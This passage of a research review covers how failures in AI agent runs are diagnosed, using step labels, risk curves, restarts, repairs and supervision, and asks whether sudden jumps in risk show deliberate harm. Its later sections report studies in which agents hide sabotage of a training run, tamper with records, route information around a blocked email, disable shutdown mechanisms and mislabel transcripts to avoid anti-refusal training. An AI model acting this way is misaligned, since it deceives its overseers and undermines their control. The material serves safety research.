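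Three newer collections are from 2026. Who&When Pro contains runs where researchers deliberately inserted an error. LongRCA covers long runs, and Shen and colleagues report that strong models have low accuracy on it. Traverse, from Rahman and colleagues, marks the first error in each run. Two annotators chose that step independently, and their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

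The table gives the best results from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues on Who&When, *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) on Who&When Pro, and six general-purpose models on Traverse.

| Benchmark | Type of run | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | automatically generated agent systems | 48% |
| Who&When | hand-built agent systems | 34% |
| Who&When Pro | runs with an inserted error | 91% |
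| Traverse | software repair | 27% |
| Traverse | terminal tasks | 32% |
| Traverse | biological data analysis | 63% |

The failed biology runs average 12 steps, compared with 28 for software repair and 35 for terminal tasks. Models often come close without finding the exact step. On software repair, GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the labeled step in 49 percent of runs.

The 91 percent on Who&When Pro comes from a method that Jin and colleagues trained on other runs from the same collection. But GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, also scored much higher there, at 64 percent, than on the two parts of Who&When, at 32 and 19 percent. Who&When Pro is also easier to guess, since a random choice is right 26 percent of the time, compared with 16 and 6 percent on the two parts of Who&When.

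When a researcher inserts an error at one step of a run that was going well, the resulting failure is guaranteed to have a single cause. The collection therefore contains no run that was already drifting towards failure. High accuracy shows that a model can find a single cause when there is one, but not that natural failures have one. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which also inserts failures into successful runs, acknowledges that relying on a language model to judge which errors fit the context also skews the mix of failures.

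### Labels against measured risk

Shen and colleagues had measured risk curves for 47 failed coding runs, so they could compare labels with those curves instead of with other labels. They gave four OpenAI models these runs, mixed with 10 successful ones, and used the instructions from Traverse. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human software engineer read 30 of the failed runs and the same 10 successful ones.

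| Reader | Failed runs read | Answered "no mistake" | Named the decisive step | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47 | 1 | 3 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 1 | 3 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 11 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 47 | 13 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 11 | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Human engineer | 30 | 7 | 2 | 1 of 10 |

The four OpenAI models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. Measurement error explains only some of this. In simulation, repeating the measurement gave the same step 28 percent of the time, and a reader who matched the measured step that often would have done so in about 53 answers.

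The models' other answers included 26 of "no mistake" and 155 that named a different step. Of those 155 answers, 67 named a step before the largest rise in risk and 88 named a step after it, including 43 that named a step after the point of no return.

The researchers also restarted the agent at least 16 times from just before and just after each labelled step. For 107 of the 162 labels, the measured risk did not rise. Some of these steps may still have mattered a little, since 16 restarts on each side would miss a true rise of 0.10 about a third of the time when the risk is near 0.5. Only 4 of the 95 distinct steps showed a rise of 0.20 or more. The human's labels did somewhat better, with no rise at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

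The labels were still better than guesses. For the two GPT-6 models, the labelled step and its neighbours accounted for an average of 16 percent of the total rise in risk, compared with 4 percent for a random step. The two models gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, yet each named the decisive step only three times. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right, especially when the judges are closely related.

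### Why readers mark a different step

Later steps often look worse than the step that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this *downstream contamination*, in which an agent that has made a mistake works from a corrupted context and produces failed commands, contradictions and repeated recovery attempts. These are easier to notice than the original error.

In the coding runs, only 3 of the readers' 138 labels fell within one step of the first failing test or similar signal. The models usually marked the step where the agent stated a wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it. As a result, 31 percent of their labels fell on code edits, although only 6 percent of decisive steps were edits.

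The labelling rules probably contribute to this. Traverse counts a step as an error only if the agent commits to a thought or action, and it excludes passive reading. In the coding runs, the agent was usually reading at the decisive step. An annotator could still mark the thought that accompanied the reading, but a wrong interpretation is easier to see once the agent writes it into the code.

Where the labels fell also depended on the shape of the curve. On cliffs, 29 of 53 labels came after the largest rise. On erosions, 46 of 109 came before it, often at an early step that looked like a mistake but did little harm. When no step accounts for much of the rise, a labeller told to name one gives an answer that the agent's behaviour doesn't support.

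### Restarting the task

One way to use a label is to abandon the run at that step and restart the task with the remaining steps. Shen and colleagues estimated the effect on tasks where their main agent succeeds 44 percent of the time. They defined the *restart point* as the first step at which restarting is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing.

| When the agent restarts | Expected success |
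|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.57 |
| At the decisive step | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 |
| Always after step 10 | 0.37 |
| At a model's label | 0.36 to 0.41 |

The labels did badly for two reasons. On failed runs, they often came too late to leave enough steps for a new attempt; OpenAI o3's came after 44 steps on average. On successful runs, the GPT-6 models would have discarded work that was about to succeed.

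The comparison favours the measured signals, because it assumes they would never restart a successful run. The researchers could not check this because they had no curves for successful runs. Measuring a curve also takes hundreds of continuations, so these figures show how much an accurate estimate of risk would help, not what an engineer can achieve today.

Shen and colleagues' real restarts succeeded 39 percent of the time, more than the estimated 26 percent for continuing but less than the predicted 45 percent. For the smaller agent, the estimated gain from the restart point was only 0.05, and restarting at the step a model labeled lost between 0.03 and 0.13. Restarting helps that agent little because it often runs out of steps.

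Reruns also help little when the agent nearly always fails. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures from 600 runs of web tasks by three multi-agent systems. Up to three complete reruns per failure repaired 6.9 percent of them. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer first, or adding a critic, repaired even fewer.

A single intervention did better. When a step looked suspicious, the researchers rebuilt the run up to that point, added an instruction tailored to the problem and let the system continue. This repaired 20.2 percent of the failures, compared with 3.7 percent for intervening at a random step. But the random interventions didn't include a tailored instruction, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right step.

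A successful rerun is also weak evidence that the fault was found. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In another case, a system had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the pages it had retrieved lacked the data. In a rerun, it gave the accepted answer of 30 percent, with a note that the answer relied on general weather patterns.

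Reading transcripts can help even without locating a step. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on step labels and used it to choose among several finished runs of the same task. Success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. Choosing among finished runs suits tasks that an agent can attempt several times in isolation, but it comes too late if an attempt has already deleted a live database.

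### Replacing one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a model could repair a failed run with one action. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. A second model read each of 62 failed runs and chose a step and a replacement action. The original agent then continued the run from the replacement five times.

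The score was the success rate of these continuations minus the success rate when the researchers replayed the agent's original action at the same step, which removes any success the agent would have achieved anyway. The best of 13 models gained 51 percentage points and the weakest gained 32, although the differences between models could be due to chance.

The exact action matters as much as the step where it is taken. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models each replaced that email, and with each replacement the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, whereas three of five succeeded with the original refund.

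These repairs could work without a sudden jump in risk. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task, so many runs probably had a high risk of failure from the start. A risk curve measures each step against what the agent usually does, so a replacement the agent would almost never choose, such as opening a document it habitually ignores, can help even when the curve is nearly flat.

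The value of a repair also depends on which agent continues the run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, tested many possible repairs to failed runs by a 7-billion-parameter model in simulated household tasks. The smaller model's success rate was 25 percentage points lower when they chose repairs by how well a 14-billion-parameter model continued from them than when they used the smaller model's own continuations. In one run, the best repair for both models was going to the fridge, but at step 0 for the smaller model and step 20 for the larger.

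A model that only read the transcript did worse still. On household failures already known to have a useful repair, its choices lost 53 points. Much of the problem was that the transcript did not show what was inside closed containers. When the researchers supplied the contents, the loss fell to 19 points, but the model still chose the best position in only 47 percent of runs.

### Predicting a failure without preventing it

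Canale and Soulis also had models supervise the shop runs step by step. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it. The supervisor could intervene only once and did not know how the run would end.

GPT-6.1 Sol was good at identifying which runs needed help, intervening in all 62 failing runs and only 3 of 25 successful ones. But its interventions raised the success rate by only 31 points, the smallest gain among the five supervisors. The gain was 45 points when it read the same failures afterwards.

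The timing and type of the model's interventions may explain the gap. It tended to act early, and 81 percent of its replacements had the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action. The agent then had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. This is evidence that good prediction can fail to prevent a bad outcome, but it doesn't show that this usually happens, because three other models showed no clear difference between supervising a run and diagnosing it afterwards.

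### What each shape calls for

One well-chosen repair can be enough on a cliff such as curve A in the database example, but a limit on accumulated risk works better for an erosion such as curve B. Suppose the risk starts at 0.10 and moves in small steps, and a monitor restarts every run that reaches 0.50. One run in five gets that far, by the limit on near misses, including every run that would have lost the database. If each restarted run again has a risk of 0.10, the overall risk falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. However, the monitor also restarts one in nine of the runs that would have ended well.

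With a limit of 0.80, the overall risk would fall further, to 1.25 percent, because fewer runs would have to start again. But a higher limit leaves less room for error if the monitor underestimates the risk or the risk suddenly jumps. If an agent can go from a low risk to a completed deletion in one step, no limit on accumulated risk will stop it, so the check has to come before the deletion itself.

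This calculation assumes a risk estimate that is exact and takes little compute, which none of these studies provides. The studies also did not compare single repairs on cliffs with single repairs on erosions. Researchers could make that comparison by applying the *ReplayRCA* test to runs with measured risk curves.

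## Does a sudden jump in risk show a deliberate choice?

A sudden jump in an agent's risk curve is weak evidence that the agent decided to do harm at that moment. Ordinary mistakes also produce jumps, and an agent firmly set on harm produces none because its risk is high from the start. Changing the agent's situation and watching how it responds is a better test. The evidence comes from failed coding tasks, test questions and simulated harm, and doesn't include a risk curve for real damage that an agent caused on purpose.

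### The case for reading intention from the shape

Whether a harm was deliberate affects the remedy. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that has put a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or merely confused, and these causes need very different fixes.

When someone decides to burn down a warehouse, a fire immediately becomes much more likely. Someone who burns it down through carelessness usually raises the risk in stages, by stacking boxes near a heater, ignoring a smell and leaving early. By analogy, a sudden jump in risk would suggest that an agent chose the harm, and a gradual rise would suggest that it blundered.

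Here, an agent causes harm deliberately if it takes an action that it understands will cause the harm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applies a similar rule to a scenario in which an AI can submit an override code that prevents a person's rescue. The paper counts the AI's behaviour as harmful only if the AI knows what the code does, and not if it believes the code will send help. An AI with either belief could submit the code at the same step, with the same jump in the risk of death.

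### Jumps without a choice

A sudden jump in risk does not always show a deliberate choice. In the database example, the jump on curve A comes from a false belief, not from a choice to destroy live data.

Real coding failures are similar. The decisive step was usually an ordinary read. Shen and colleagues suggest that the important event at such a step may be the agent adopting an interpretation, not receiving information.

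Some jumps don't even involve a mistaken belief. In the arithmetic problem where Bigelow and colleagues found a fork at an opening bracket, the brackets only introduced details the answer didn't need, such as a unit. The jump there shows where a random draw settled the outcome. The researchers point out that a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the rest of the story to match, but a language model might. In their interpretation, people usually have some intention before they speak, while a model without hidden reasoning works out what to say as it goes.

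New information can also cause a jump after an agent has made its choice. Suppose an agent has decided to delete a database, but only if no backup exists. Its risk jumps when it reads the backup log and finds it empty. The agent does intend the harm, but it formed that intention before the jump, which happened when it discovered the opportunity.

### Choices without a jump

Risk can jump only if the outcome was still uncertain just before the jump. When an agent is already strongly disposed to cause a harm, its individual steps can add very little risk, as on a coding task that is bound to fail.

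*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated workplaces in which agents came close to this. In one, an AI company was about to start a training run that the agent had objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, so its risk of interfering was about 0.95 before it had taken a step. It hid the interference in 11 of those runs and told the team in the other eight. A risk curve for hidden sabotage would therefore start near 0.55 and could still jump suddenly.

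A high starting risk doesn't show intention either. In another scenario, a startup founder asked the agent to tidy up company files that recorded a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs. But Lynch and colleagues conclude that models that went along with harmful requests had generally failed to notice the harm.

An aim can also influence an agent gradually, much as the hints and applicants' names did in the experiments on written reasoning. In a third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at an AI company that was publishing a misleading safety result. After the system blocked its email to outside auditors, Claude gave a hesitant employee the evidence, kept sending her updates, and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to score this behavior automatically, because it consisted of "a sequence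 of individually reasonable disclosures". The risk curve for such a run could easily show erosion, even though the agent was working towards a goal.

### How far a cliff should move a judgement

Bayes' rule shows how much the shape is worth. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a deletion was deliberate, and then learns that the risk curve is a cliff. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by

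(share of cliffs among deliberate harms) / (share of cliffs among mistakes).

In the coding failures of the two agents that Shen and colleagues studied, 37 of 107 curves (about 35 percent) were cliffs. The investigator could use that share for mistakes. Nobody has measured the share for deliberate harms, so the table includes several possible values.

| Share of deliberate harms that are cliffs | Chance it was deliberate, given a cliff | Chance it was deliberate, given an erosion |
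|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| 35% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 13.1% | 0% |

Even if every deliberate harm involved a sudden jump in risk, seeing a jump would raise the chance that the harm was deliberate only from 5 to 13 percent. If deliberate agents usually raise risk gradually, as in the first row, a sudden jump is slight evidence of a mistake.

The 35 percent is only a rough estimate of how often accidental deletions are cliffs, because such deletions usually start from a much lower risk than these coding failures did. If they are cliffs more than 35 percent of the time, a cliff is even weaker evidence of a deliberate choice.

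### When a model settles on an answer

An investigator who looks for the choice in the agent's written reasoning may place it too late, because a model can settle on an answer long before writing it down. Boppana and colleagues used three methods to track when two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settled on an answer. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity. They interrupted the model and made it answer at once. They also asked another language model to judge from the text so far whether the first model had reached an answer.

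The probe and the forced answers were accurate from early in the reasoning on general-knowledge questions, well before the text revealed the answer. All three methods began near chance on graduate-level science questions and improved gradually, so the model seems to have worked out its answers during the reasoning.

In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to the general-knowledge questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent at every step. One question was what the term "New World Order" had meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. But on a question about the programming language Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where the model identified a difference between two versions of the language.

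The timing varied by model and type of question. On the general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write that it was reconsidering soon after a shift in the probe's confidence. This did not hold on the science questions, and GPT-OSS tended to write that it was reconsidering before the probe's confidence shifted. The point at which a model states a choice is therefore not a reliable sign of when it made that choice.

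Studies of tool use also disagree about the timing. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the internal activity that predicted the decision, the decision flipped in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

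But *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that a model's decision to intervene became predictable only near the end of its reasoning. When the same model answered without reasoning, the decision was predictable from the prompt. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) finds both patterns in one family of models. Unnecessary tool calls became predictable during the reasoning, while failures to make a needed call were largely predictable from the prompt.

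None of these experiments involved harm. A probe also can't distinguish a choice from a discovery, since its prediction may jump when a model decides to do something or notices a fact.

### Do failures on long tasks look purposeful?

If long runs mostly fail in haphazard ways, deliberate harm should be a less likely explanation from the outset. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that they do. They usually sampled at least 30 responses to each question and divided the error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average response is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the responses differ from one another. They define

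error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. A model whose wrong answers cancel out on average scores 1.

If an outcome is either bad or not and its starting risk is p, then under squared error, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so error-incoherence is 1 − p. The variance also equals the total expected squared movement of the risk curve. Error-incoherence therefore depends on the starting risk, not on whether one step or many settled the outcome.

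Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true for attempts at the same question or coding task, when the researchers compared longer and shorter ones that were about equally successful.

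The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The researchers expect that future failures will often resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal, except where training rewards the wrong goal.

RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that almost never errs can still score close to 1 on this measure, and the score doesn't show how well the model pursues its goals. Members of the research team replied under the post, accepting that the term had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, but they defended the finding about length.

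*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that finding. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, in which case the effect would come from the questions rather than the models.

RobertM also complains that the paper ignores models that scheme. One of the researchers replied that a schemer would consistently reach the same unwanted outcome, so it would show up as bias. This is true only if the schemer acts in most runs. Gemini's hidden sabotage, in 11 of 20 runs, has an error-incoherence of 0.45. An agent that sabotages its work in one run out of 100 has an error-incoherence of 0.99, however carefully it plans each time, so this measure can't distinguish rare deliberate harm from rare accidents.

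### Better tests of deliberateness

*Model Incrimination* describes six simulated environments in which researchers can practise finding out why a model misbehaved, starting with a list of possible explanations. The simplest approach is to read the agent's reasoning. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses this approach to separate harms an agent planned from mistakes it made while pursuing a harmless goal. But models can write justifications for decisions they have already made, so changing something and running the agent again is more reliable.

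Suppose the deleted database also held a record of the agent's past errors, and an investigator suspects that the agent wanted to get rid of it. The investigator could restart the run with one of these changes:

| Change | If the deletion was a mistake | If the agent wanted the records gone |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the conclusion that the folder is stale | it returns only if the evidence is misleading | the agent finds another reason to delete the folder |
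| Tell the agent that the folder is in use | the agent leaves it alone | the agent may delete it anyway |
| Block the deletion | the agent frees space elsewhere | the agent looks for another way to destroy the records |
| Tell the agent that a copy of the records exists elsewhere | little changes | the agent has less reason to delete them |

The first change resembles the experiment in which Macar and colleagues removed sentences from a model's reasoning and found that blackmail plans tended to come back. A plan that comes back was not an accident of wording, but a misunderstanding can also come back, for instance if the misleading file that caused it is still there.

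If the agent carries on after being told about the harm, that is clearer evidence of a deliberate choice, because ignorance can no longer explain its behavior. If it stops, the result is more ambiguous, since a warning might also deter an agent that knew all along. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an apparent case of self-preservation in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems. They stopped once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, which suggests that they had been unsure which instruction to follow.

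Blocking one route can show what an agent is trying to achieve. When the assistant lost its own access to outsiders, it turned to a colleague, so it was evidently trying to get the information out. Persistence alone is weak evidence of harmful intent, because an agent with a harmless task will also look for ways around an obstacle. The investigator has to check whether the new routes lead to the harm or only help complete the task.

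The best example of changing the payoff comes from Lynch and colleagues. They gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, they told the models that transcripts with that label would be used to train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, they told them that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used for this training instead.

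| Model | Wrong labels when the correct label would discourage refusals | Wrong labels when the wrong label would discourage refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Confusion about the question would have produced similar error rates in both versions. The question was somewhat ambiguous, and a stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's first figure to 6.7 percent, mostly because the model declined to give a label. But with the original definition and an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7 percent of the time. The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models are more reliable.

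A risk curve would have shown little of this, because Mythos Preview's average risk of giving a wrong label was already 0.856 at the start.

*Position* (2026) recommends that researchers making any such claim also show that a change affects the suspect behaviour more than similar harmless behaviour, and that they test at least one competing explanation.

One competing explanation is that the model thinks its actions have no real consequences. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an investigation that found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats test environments as puzzles or simulations without consequences. In the training-run scenario, it remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference. A model that believes it is playing a game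 may choose its actions deliberately without expecting them to harm anyone.
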